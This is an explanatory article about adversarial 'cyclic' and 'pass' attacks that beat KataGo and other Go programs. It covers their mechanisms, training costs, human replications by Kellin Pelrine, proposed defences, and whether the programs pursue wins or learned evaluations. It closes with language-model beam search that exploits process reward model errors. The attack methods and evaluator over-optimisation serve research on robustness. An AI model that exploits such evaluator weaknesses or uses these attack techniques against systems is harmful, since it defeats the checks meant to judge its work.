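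The large difference suggests that convolutions contribute to the error, although the vision transformer shows that it can occur without them. But Ju and colleagues tested only the old adversary, which had trained against KataGo. The vision transformer also did well against that adversary, but lost most of its games to a version of the adversary trained against the transformer. The hybrid's 23.9% is therefore a lower bound on a suitable attack's success rate.

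The convolutional network had learned only from human games, yet the attack still beat it in 70% of games, so self-play is not necessary for this error either. Training on human games and training by self-play may both fail because rings are rare in ordinary games.

### Signs of the error inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for where in KataGo's network the misjudgement arises. They compared activations, the numbers each layer computes for each point on the board. A layer has 256 channels, each with one activation per point.

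One comparison used pairs of nearly identical positions, with the ring intact in one and broken in the other. Another gave the same ring position to nine versions of the network, the last two of which had trained on rings. With the earlier versions, the researchers could separate the effect of this training from the gradual change that ordinary training produces.

The ring-trained networks differed little from the 2022 network up to about layer 11. The difference grew in later layers, especially from about layer 21. At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board. The same channels changed when the researchers kept the network fixed and broke the ring. They also changed, though less strongly, in a position where the ring was safe.

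This suggests that training on rings mainly affected later processing and changed little about how the early layers represent the stones. The finding fits Wu's explanation, since information needs many layers to travel around a large ring in a convolutional network. But it also fits other explanations, because almost any judgement about a large group would have to form in the later layers.

Comparing activations also cannot show that these channels cause the wrong estimate. A researcher could test this by altering the channels while the network evaluates a ring and checking whether its estimate of the winner becomes correct.

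### Local rules, narrow training or deep learning in general

The evidence counts against the simplest form of Wu's explanation, that convolutions alone cause the problem. The adversaries are further evidence against it, because they are small convolutional networks and usually evaluate the rings well enough to capture them. A convolutional network can therefore learn to handle at least some rings.

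A weaker form of Wu's idea may still hold. Convolutions may make it easier to learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, but any network, including a transformer, might learn such a rule because it works in nearly all training games.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions in which its rule fails. KataGo quickly learned to stop each known attack, which supports this view.

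But a lack of rings in training cannot be the entire explanation. During the nine rounds, KataGo played nearly a fifth of its retraining games against opponents that attacked rings, and it still failed against new variants. However, the nine adversaries were closely related, and the retraining began from a network that had already learned to misjudge rings, so the experiment does not show what a network would learn if it trained on many different rings from the start.

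The remaining possibility is that deep learning in general tends to produce rules that fail on rare patterns, even after many examples. The gift attack, which exploits a different pattern, is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a lack of variety in self-play. The experiments cannot isolate deep learning as the cause because all the programs in them are deep networks. Training the same network against much more varied opponents would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

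### What the attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues measure a program's robustness partly by the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate while using no more computation per move than the program. Nobody can find the true minimum, so every successful attack gives only an upper limit on it.

An adversary that wins half its games against a program reveals a special weakness only if it took much less compute to train than the program did, because repeating the program's entire training would also produce an equal opponent.

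In the table, the total includes the compute used to train every earlier adversary that an attack was developed from. The last-stage figure covers only the training added to produce that attack. Both are percentages of the compute used to train the victim.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Total cost | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 4% |
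| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% | 5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (cyclic attack) | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
| KataGo after nine rounds (final adversary) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds (fresh adversary) | 512 | 81% | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 73% |

The original attack appears here at 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.

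The repairs did make attacks more difficult. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, describes new attacks as harder to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo, and as needing more compute to train. But an attacker who already has a working adversary can adapt it with little compute, as the 0.7% figure for the May 2024 network shows. The vision transformer is the exception, because its own training was so short. Its vulnerability is evidence about the cause of the error, but not about how much compute an attack on a fully trained transformer would need.

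Within the nine rounds, the attack stages also took 5,114 processor-days in total, about 18 times as many as the 282 for the defence stages. KataGo can quickly learn to stop a known attack, so the main obstacle for this method is the compute needed to find new ones.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because their modified version of KataGo could not run them without further programming. They attacked the strongest network of the previous design, also from May 2024.

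KataGo has since received updates unrelated to rings. Version 1.16.0, announced on KataGo's training site in April 2025, records new training data and supports boards up to 50 by 50 points. The site also added a page of extra networks from outside the main training run. The notes for version 1.16.5, released in 2026, include bug fixes and an invitation to contribute computing time to the continuing training.

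It is therefore unclear how well the official networks of 2025 and 2026 judge cyclic positions, or whether anyone has trained a new adversary against them. The public code for the attacks, AlignmentResearch's *Go Attack*, last changed around mid-2024. This weakly suggests that its developers have not attacked a newer network, but other people could have done so with their own code. Testing the newer networks against the old adversaries would provide little evidence, because all three official networks that researchers attacked after the ring training began had learned to stop the earlier attacks but then lost many games to a new one.

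### Repairs that Tseng and colleagues proposed but did not test

If KataGo can learn to stop any fixed attack, training it against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually teach it to stop all of them. This would require a way to find attacks using less compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal activations during training instead of searching for a complete strategy that makes it fail.

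Population methods would address the lack of variety in self-play more directly. In policy-space response oracles, the program keeps a growing set of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of the others. DeepMind's AlphaStar used a related method, a league of competing players, for the video game StarCraft II. Such methods need more computation than self-play, and they would have to produce opponents that differ substantially, which the nine rounds did not achieve.

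Other methods aim for an equilibrium strategy. Counterfactual regret minimisation repeatedly shifts a player towards the moves that would have done better in earlier games. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to very large games. DeepNash, a DeepMind program, uses a different method to approximate an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is far larger than that of Go. An exact equilibrium would leave no cyclic weakness, but an approximation could still be wrong in the rare positions that an adversary looks for.

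Tseng and colleagues also suggest a program that keeps learning while others attack it. The programs attacked so far did not change while under attack, so the adversaries could refine a single exploit over many games. A program that learned from its losses could remove a weakness after the first few defeats, but an attacker who had trained on a private copy could still exploit it in those first games.

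## Games by human players and on public servers

People have used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo and several other programs, even though they can't query KataGo's network before every move, as the adversary could. Their games are not controlled experiments, and players are more likely to publish wins than losses. Still, the games help show whether the error is specific to one network and one attacker.

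### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the attack study and analysed its games as its Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and had no computer help during his own games. A February 2023 post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, tentatively gives his level as sixth dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. The project's *Human games* page lists his results.

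| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the KGS server | Bot's own settings | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | Bot's own settings | Won |
| KataGo | 100,000 | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | Won |

JBXKata005 ran a custom version of KataGo and had no connection to the researchers. It was then the strongest bot available on KGS, an online Go server. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Because they played only 15 games, his true win rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, relaying a Financial Times report, described the result as a rare human win since AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

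Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each game. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine. General skill at Go therefore cannot explain Pelrine's win. In the nine-stone game, the bot had Pelrine's bait surrounded from the start, which made the attack slightly harder to set up. By move 141 he had surrounded the bot's ring, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved it. The bot missed every chance, lost the ring and resigned.

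Pelrine set the same trap as the adversary, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In the published game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the bait in place by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to close the gap in the ring, so its mistake was failing to defend the ring later. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones.

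Even with 100,000 visits, search did not correct the error in time to prevent these wins. Nobody replayed the same positions with less search, so it is unknown whether search made any decision worse.

### The adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, a level the researchers estimate is already superhuman.

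Each program played fewer than 150 games, so the true win rates could be roughly 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. These ranges overlap too much to tell which program is more vulnerable.

Even a few wins are significant for an adversary that loses to Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice. Wang pointed out in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who wins 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250. He also confirmed that the adversary beat both programs by capturing rings.

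In the same discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, gave two possible reasons for the low win rates. One was that programs differ in style, so some may happen to choose moves that interfere with the trap. The other, which he thought more important, was that the adversary had trained only against KataGo. He expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently. Pelrine's six wins in nine games against Leela Zero fit this explanation, although Leela Zero used less search in those games.

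### Wins against other programs

Other players have since used the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. They do not give the number of attempts, so the list shows that these programs are vulnerable but not how often the attack succeeds.

The evidence is weaker for Golaxy, another Chinese program. In early 2023, Tony Wang cited a Bilibili video in which KataGo, Golaxy and FineArt all misjudged prepared positions with rings. He noted that this did not prove a player could reach such a position in a game against Golaxy or FineArt. Tseng and colleagues later listed Golaxy among the programs vulnerable to the attack, but a misjudged test position is weaker evidence than a win in a complete game.

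Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program modelled on AlphaZero. All three misjudged them badly, as KataGo did. Together with the human wins, this is strong evidence that the programs share the error. The programs probably all combine convolutional networks with training similar to AlphaZero's, so the wins do not show what causes the error.

### The adversary's month on KGS

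The cyclic adversary earned its rank of about 17 kyu during a month of public play on KGS, under the name Adversary 0. KGS ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan, so the adversary was 25 ranks below JBXKata005, which held 9 dan.

The adversary's games against bots reproduced the cyclic attack. Its games against people also reproduced the finding that novices can beat it. A single rank describes such a player poorly because its results depend so much on who it plays.

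KGS ranks are also only a rough measure of strength. Wang and colleagues warn that people concentrate less there than in tournaments, and that some may secretly use a program. People can play a bot repeatedly and learn its habits, while the bot stays the same. However, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 ranks.

### Rings in ordinary games

Players who attack a program create rings on purpose, so their wins do not show how often the error affects ordinary games. Wu estimated that a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason probably arises in fewer than 0.1% of games. He knew of a notable case in professional tournaments and leagues only every few years, and it usually made news in the Go world.

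The error must affect even fewer ordinary games than that, because a ring only matters if the program misplays it, the opponent takes advantage, and the capture is large enough to change the winner. This rarity helps explain why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the error from 2019 to 2022, although KataGo was in public use.

Online players also contributed positions with rings to KataGo's training. About two months after this training began, Wu reported that the network's estimates had changed dramatically in many such positions and were still improving, but that some kinds of ring position seemed harder to learn than others.

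Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert, again Pelrine, replicated the attacks on the repaired programs, both the KataGo networks that had trained on rings and the vision transformer. These results are not independent of his earlier wins, but they show that a person can understand and use the new attacks as well as the original.

All these games date from 2024 or earlier. They are therefore not direct evidence about the networks that KataGo's developers have released since.

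### Is KataGo superhuman?

Human wins against KataGo started a dispute over whether to call it superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues), the early version of a study, presented at a 2022 workshop, called KataGo "near-superhuman" at the search settings the researchers had attacked. The 2023 version, for which they attacked KataGo running with much more search, called it superhuman.

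That label depends on a chain of estimates. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The researchers calculated that this record alone supports only a win rate above about 83% against such players, but they assumed at least 90% against the strongest human. They then used games between programs to compare ELF OpenGo with KataGo, and estimated that KataGo with 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human.

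These steps rely on Elo ratings, and the cyclic adversary violates their assumptions. The estimate may still be about right for ordinary opponents, but it doesn't predict results against someone who knows the attack.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it. Some commenters objected that a computer deserved part of the credit, because an algorithm had found the strategy by training against KataGo with considerable resources. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and that the match score counts wherever a player's knowledge comes from. Pelrine also had to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions, which is part of playing Go well, because he could not memorise a fixed sequence of moves.

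The comparison with chess preparation is limited, as the author also recognised. A computer might find weaknesses in chess champion Magnus Carlsen's play, but probably only ones that another very strong player could exploit. The cyclic adversary plays Go like a novice and still beats KataGo, so KataGo's weakness looks more serious than an ordinary gap in a champion's preparation.

Others prefer to qualify the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who led the attack research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by Gleave's organisation, FAR AI, keeps the word but rejects the assumption that a superhuman program will always recognise such attacks.

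One argument for judging a program by its average results is that people normally judge players this way. They don't usually doubt a champion's strength because of one bad loss, and most people who play KataGo do not know the cyclic attack. But an average also depends on the opponents. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary players but only one in 15 against players who know the attack, as JBXKata005 did against Pelrine. It wins 99% of its games overall if 1% of its opponents know the attack, but only 53% if half of them do.

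The case for judging a program by its worst-case results is that opponents may look for its weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard of this kind, called human robustness. Under this standard, an observer who knows where the program will go wrong may ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of its decisions. The program is human-robust if that person, without hindsight, could never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result this way.

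"Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons, such as when a beginner captures stones needlessly and happens to remove a threat. The standard applies only to a specified set of opponents. Otherwise no program could meet it, because one can imagine an opponent that easily beats the program but resigns as soon as a person takes over.

None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues tested meets this standard, because an amateur can stop the attacks almost every time. But the standard is very demanding, because the observer chooses when the person takes over. A program can therefore fail the test and still beat the same person in nearly every full game. A human champion who overlooked one obvious capture would also fail. However, an opponent cannot usually make a champion repeat that mistake, whereas Pelrine captured JBXKata005's ring in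 all 15 games they played without a handicap.

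## Which objective such an agent pursues

When KataGo leaves a threatened ring undefended, it may be playing to win but wrongly predicting that the ring will survive, or it may be playing for positions that its value network rates highly, including this one. More search should help in the first case, but in the second it would make KataGo pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Both explanations are possible because these programs have a partly explicit objective. Their designers specified the goal for finished games, and the programs use a learned estimate in its place for unfinished ones.

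### Mistaken beliefs, high evaluations or a summary of behaviour

The more familiar explanation treats the program as an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible result a utility, weights it by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. In a game without draws, the expected utility of a move a is

EU(a) = P(win | a) · (+1) + P(loss | a) · (−1)

The rules of the game set the utility of each outcome, and the network estimates how likely each outcome is. An estimate of v = 0.98 is therefore a belief that the program will win 99% of the time. If the position is actually lost, that belief is false, but the program still has the correct goal.

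People who hold this view can point out that an unlimited tree search over the real rules would eventually reach finished games below every move, so the network's errors would stop mattering. They regard the network as a store of past results that lets the program search less deeply. But no real search of a Go opening comes close to being exhaustive, which weakens their argument.

The rival view is that the search in effect pursues high evaluations, even when they are wrong. An argument by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, bears on this view. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward does not automatically become the goal of the agent it trains, but strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may therefore develop a tendency to put rubbish in bins but no interest in the reward itself.

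In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust an agent's choice of actions directly, without planning, so it does not directly cover AlphaZero. Turner also accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over all possible futures, would maximise reward. AlphaZero also plans, but usually towards learned estimates, and its search seldom reaches an actual result. On Turner's view, the complete program therefore does not optimise the result of the game.

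Turner's other argument concerns agents that look for plans an evaluator will rate highly. An overrated plan meets that aim as well as a good one, so the agent is partly searching for plans the evaluator overrates. The problem grows as the agent compares more plans, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Turner does not object to every use of an evaluator. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the most promising runs little risk, because three plans expose few of the evaluator's possible mistakes. AlphaZero's policy network gives it some of this protection by keeping most of the search on a few plausible moves.

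On a third view, there is no fact about an agent's objective beyond what helps us predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, a way of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One of his examples was a chess computer. We could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or code, but it is far easier to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

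Decision theory has a similar "as-if" interpretation. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not require the agent to store or compute that function. On this interpretation, a description of a program's goal is a summary of its choices.

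### Reversing win and loss in AlphaZero

A thought experiment can distinguish these views. If someone edited AlphaZero's rules after training so that a win counted as −1 and a loss as +1, but left the network unchanged, how the agent then played would depend on its design.

Suppose a Go game is nearly over and the opponent has just passed, so AlphaZero can end the game by passing too. If it is behind, passing now returns +1, so it passes and deliberately loses. If it is ahead, passing returns −1, so it plays on in a position its network still rates as excellent.

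In the opening, almost every leaf gets its value from the old network, so the edit has no effect and AlphaZero builds a winning position as before.

Somewhere in between, the two influences balance. Let f be the share of visits below each move that end in a finished game. Move X leads to a win under the old rules, and the network values the unfinished positions below it at 0.8. Move Y leads to a loss, and the network values those positions at −0.8. After the edit, the search values are

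Q(X) = 0.8 · (1 − f) − f = 0.8 − 1.8f

Q(Y) = −0.8 · (1 − f) + f = −0.8 + 1.8f

AlphaZero chooses the winning move when f is below about 44% and the losing move when f is above that. For most of the game, it therefore plays towards a result that it avoids at the end.

If we describe AlphaZero as an agent with beliefs and a goal, the edit changed the goal and made nearly all its beliefs false, since the network now predicts +1 where the program will get −1. If we describe it as pursuing high evaluations, we don't need to explain its opening moves, because the evaluations have not changed, but we do need to explain the end of the game, where exact results override the network. As summaries of its behaviour, "it wants to win" predicts the early moves and "it wants to lose" predicts the late ones. To predict both, we can say that AlphaZero values finished positions by the new rules and all others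 by the old network.

If the program then trained on games with the reversed results, the network would learn to predict them, and AlphaZero would play to lose from the first move. We could say that the training corrected its beliefs or that it replaced its goal. Either way, rewriting the rules changes only a small part of the play until the network has learned them.

### The same change in MuZero and KataGo

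In board games, the edit to the rules about winning would not affect how a trained MuZero plays. Its search never uses those rules, so it would try to win under the old ones until the last move. This makes it harder to locate MuZero's goal in the rules, because the only trace of the goal during a game is in the weights the network learned in training.

KataGo appears to take the value of a finished position from the rules, so it should respond to the edit as AlphaZero does. But it also receives the komi as an input, so a user can change part of the goal without retraining. Suppose Black is heading for a 12-point lead on the board, which wins with a komi of 7.5 but loses with 17.5. If someone raises the komi from 7.5 to 17.5 only in the code that scores finished games, KataGo as Black will still evaluate its position as winning until the search gets close to the end of the game. If they also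 change the network's input, KataGo's estimates fall immediately and it starts to play for more points.

This works because KataGo trained on games with different komi, including a few with values this high. But no komi can express the reversed goal, since an extra point never hurts under any komi. Instructions can therefore change KataGo's goal only within the range of goals it trained on.

A programmer could have a much larger effect by reversing the sign of every value that enters the search, including the network's estimates.

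| Edit after training | Play in the opening | Play near the end |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero: reverse finished results | To win | To lose |
| MuZero, board games: reverse finished results | To win | To win |
| KataGo: reverse finished results | To win | To lose |
| KataGo: change komi in the scoring and the input | To win under the new komi | To win under the new komi |
| All three: reverse every value in the search | To lose | To lose |

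If every value were reversed, the program would play to lose, even though the network had learned nothing new. It would do this poorly, since its policy network would still suggest winning moves. The value estimates would also be less reliable, because they are based on both players trying to win. But the same network can be used for two opposite goals, as we would expect if its output is a prediction and the goal lies in how the search uses it.

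### Error of belief or error of objective

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire leads an agent to change the world to match it. A value estimate has both directions of fit, because the program adjusts the estimate to match the results of games during training and chooses moves to obtain a high estimate during search.

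Choices alone cannot settle which description is right. A program that values a lost position at 0.98 may be 99% sure of winning. It would choose the same moves if it knew that it was losing and valued positions of this kind at 0.98 for their own sake. More generally, for any probabilities p(s) and utilities u(s) of the possible states s, and any other probabilities q(s) that are never zero,

Σ p(s) · u(s) = Σ q(s) · [p(s) · u(s) / q(s)]

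An agent with beliefs q and the utilities in square brackets therefore ranks its actions as the original agent does, provided we make the same adjustment for every action. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, but his probabilities are unique only if we assume that a result is worth the same in every state.

With game programs, we can also examine the code and the training. The value network is trained to predict results, and AlphaZero discards the network's estimate when its search reaches a finished game. KataGo also lowers estimates that a deeper search has contradicted elsewhere in the tree. An agent that valued high estimates for their own sake would have no reason to give them up. "Mistaken belief" therefore better describes most value errors in AlphaZero and KataGo.

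The sudden fall in KataGo's confidence during cyclic attacks also looks like a belief being revised in response to evidence. But a program that pursued high evaluations would show the same fall when its network finally detected the danger, so the fall alone does not rule out that description. KataGo's choice of move when its search finds the drop in advance is more informative. The search includes the low values found further down a line, and with enough visits KataGo often gave up the move that had looked best and saved the ring.

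In most of these cases, however, the search could not reach the end of the game, so the low values that corrected the network's estimate came from the same network at later positions. The pass attack is a clearer example, because the result under the rules two moves later contradicted the network's estimate, and a small search was enough to change the decision.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often do not distinguish a Go program's capability from its alignment, meaning whether its aims match those of its designers. If a Go program loses, we normally call it weak and do not ask whether it was trying to win. This is mostly harmless in Go, where the rules define success completely, but in tasks where they do not, it can lead us to overlook what the system is trying to do.

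### The opponent that the estimate assumes

KataGo's estimates predict the results of games against a copy of itself. An estimated 99% chance of winning can therefore be correct for self-play and still be a very bad forecast against the cyclic adversary. Some of KataGo's apparent errors come from this difference in opponent, not from a mistake about the position or the goal.

KataGo's high estimate of its chances against a copy of itself could remain accurate even after the ring can no longer be saved. If the copy would overlook the capture, KataGo would win most of its games against the copy, although the position is lost under perfect play. The estimate becomes wrong as a prediction of those games only when the copy would find the capture too.

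The mistake in such a case is the assumption that the opponent chooses moves as KataGo would. This could be called a false belief about the opponent, but KataGo's network has no output that represents such a belief and could change when the opponent plays strangely. The assumption comes from the training games and from how the search predicts replies. It would also apply to other goals, because retraining KataGo by self-play under new rules would again produce estimates for games against a copy of itself.

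### When no result ever arrives

KataGo's training games nearly always end with a result that its value estimates can be checked against. An agent without finished episodes may have to learn from its own later estimates instead.

Consider an agent that chooses between two rooms it can never leave. It receives no reward in either, and nobody has defined what would count as success there. The network happens to value every state in the left room at 0.9 and every state in the right room at 0.1. The agent trains each estimate to match the next one, without discounting:

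target for V(s) = V(next state)

The target and the estimate are both always 0.9 in the left room and 0.1 in the right room. The training error is zero, and the agent will choose the left room every time. More experience does not help, and neither does a deeper search, because every leaf returns the same number.

Discounting would remove this error. If there were no rewards and the network learned its targets exactly, the discount in MuZero's Atari targets would shrink both values by 3% in each round of updates, halving them after about 23 rounds. Real Atari games also award points, so the estimates depend partly on something outside the network.

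The 0.9 can be a false belief only if something could make it true. If the designers cared about some later fact, such as whether a bridge will stand for a century, the estimate can be false even if the agent never finds out. If they left success undefined in the two rooms, no fact could make the estimate wrong. It then acts as the agent's objective, and Turner's description fits better than one based on beliefs.

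### Search as amplification

In the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew a different lesson from the design, about how an agent improves. He calls the tree search amplification because it chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training then teaches the network to imitate those moves.

A conventional reinforcement learner needs a reward function, and Christiano worries that nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. He saw an alternative in AlphaGo Zero, whose training moves towards a fixed point, a policy that further search would leave unchanged. If designers could find an amplification step that makes an agent more capable without changing its aims, they could repeat it to produce an agent that is both powerful and aligned.

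Christiano wrote that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. When a reader asked why, another answered that optimising an imperfect utility function strongly enough leads away from what people wanted. Christiano preferred an agent that thinks for longer, for example by splitting a question into parts and calling itself to answer each one. He offered this as a research direction and reported no experiment.

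Comments below the post point out that every simulated game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play, and that this result keeps the learned policy grounded in reality. An agent that only splits questions and imitates its own combined answers has no comparable signal. A participant who defended Christiano's scheme accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable.

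The earlier example of an overrated move shows what could happen without that signal. Two rounds of search and imitation raised the move's probability from 10% to 93%, and a third would bring it to about 98%, if the value estimates never changed. Amplification and imitation alone would thus make the policy agree with the value network, right or wrong. In AlphaGo Zero the finished games can change those estimates. (Christiano's post mentions a rollout that shows who wins, but AlphaGo Zero's search has none.)

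### Language models that search against a learned scorer

Search guided by a learned evaluator is also common in work on language models. To solve a mathematical problem, one model generates a solution step by step, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each partial solution. Beam search generates several versions of the next step, keeps the highest-scoring ones and continues from them. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N complete solutions and uses the scorer only to choose among their answers.

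Like MuZero's search, these searches have no access to the correct answers, even though the designers know them during training. A wrong solution can therefore keep a high score until the search ends.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a model from Google's PaLM 2 family on 500 competition problems for school students. Their scorer estimated how likely the model was to reach the right answer from a partial solution, so it closely resembled a value network. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with a small budget, but as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, its advantage shrank and it often fell behind.

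On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search gave worse results as its budget increased. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest no method made much progress. Some searches produced repetitive steps with little content, or solutions of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues interpret this as search exploiting the scorer's errors, which would make it an example of search amplification. They infer this from the outputs and the pattern across levels, and did not repeat the search with corrected scores.

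Looking up to three steps ahead before scoring each candidate was generally the weakest method at an equal budget. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to it, because three extra steps per candidate mean the same budget covers only a quarter as many candidates.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, isolated the role of the scorer by changing only the scores and keeping the language models and the beam search fixed. One version used a trained process reward model. The other used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, so the search in effect favored the solutions each model was most confident about. The test had 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The widest search kept four partial solutions and compared 16 candidates at each step.

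| Model | Scored by perplexity: no search → widest search | Scored by trained model: no search → widest search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The same search helped all three models with one scorer and none of them with the other. Chance could explain either of the two declines, because the standard errors are 1.3 and 3.4 points for Llama's results and 1.6 and 2.7 points for Mistral's. The models are also small and date from 2024.

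Dalal and colleagues explain the results by selection bias. If correct solutions are better than wrong ones by Δ and the scores have independent errors of standard deviation σ, they predict that search helps up to about

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

candidates and may do harm beyond that. For Δ = σ the limit is about 2.6 candidates, and for Δ = 3σ about 91.

The formula marks the point where the best-scoring wrong candidate overtakes the correct one on average. Search can still be better than no search beyond that point. The earlier example of 20 moves had Δ = σ and was far beyond this limit, yet choosing by the estimates did much better than a random guess. If errors are independent and equally large for all candidates, and correct solutions score higher on average, choosing by score cannot be worse than choosing at random. For search to do worse than no search, the errors would therefore have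 to be systematic, such as better scores for fluent but wrong steps. Dalal and colleagues found examples of this in 25 cases where a single attempt was right and the widest search was wrong. The search had consistently chosen a solution with a better score.

Unlike AlphaZero's tree search, beam search also cannot return to a partial solution it has dropped. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) traced failed searches and found that in 77% to 89% of them, the scorer had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. Guided search beat plain sampling when each produced one solution per problem, but with 32, plain sampling was more likely to include at least one correct solution. That measure rewards variety, however, and does not show which method would give the better final answer.

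Being able to return to dropped lines does not seem to be enough either. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo tree search was among the best guided methods but did not beat best-of-N, despite using more compute. The scorer estimated the value of partial solutions poorly and became less reliable as solutions grew longer.

A search can also allow for errors in its scorer. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, treat each score as uncertain and keep a set of partial solutions that combines high scores with variety. This improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average without retraining either model. The gain suggests that part of the damage came from treating the scores as exact, which designers can change even when they cannot improve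 the scorer.

### What carries over from Go

If designers change what counts as success for any agent that plans with learned estimates, but leave those estimates unchanged, the agent should follow the new goal only where its search applies the new definition. MuZero is the extreme case because its search never applies it.

Exact results within the search matter here too. A search over written solutions never reaches an exact result that contradicts its scorer, as happened in the searches that defeated the pass attack, so the scorer's accuracy limits the benefit of extra computation. Search also has less to gain where the policy's first suggestions are usually right, which is consistent with the losses that Snell and colleagues found on easy problems.

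In the attacks on KataGo, however, a second program exploited the evaluator's errors, and KataGo's own search worked against that program. A language model's beam search has no opponent, and the search itself generates the candidates and selects those the evaluator overrates. Evidence that more search protects KataGo therefore does not show that it would protect a language model using beam search.

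Other reassuring features of Go come from its rules. The program can compute the next position exactly, and self-play supplies as many finished games as the available compute allows, each with an undisputed result. No legal move can alter the scoring code. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. That choice cannot arise in Go, because the rules that award the +1 also define winning.

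The objective such an agent is given and the one people intend can differ only if people want something other than what the rules reward. The pass attack was close to such a case because KataGo lost under the programmed scoring in games that a human referee would have awarded it. AlphaProof runs the same risk when its formal statement mistranslates a problem.
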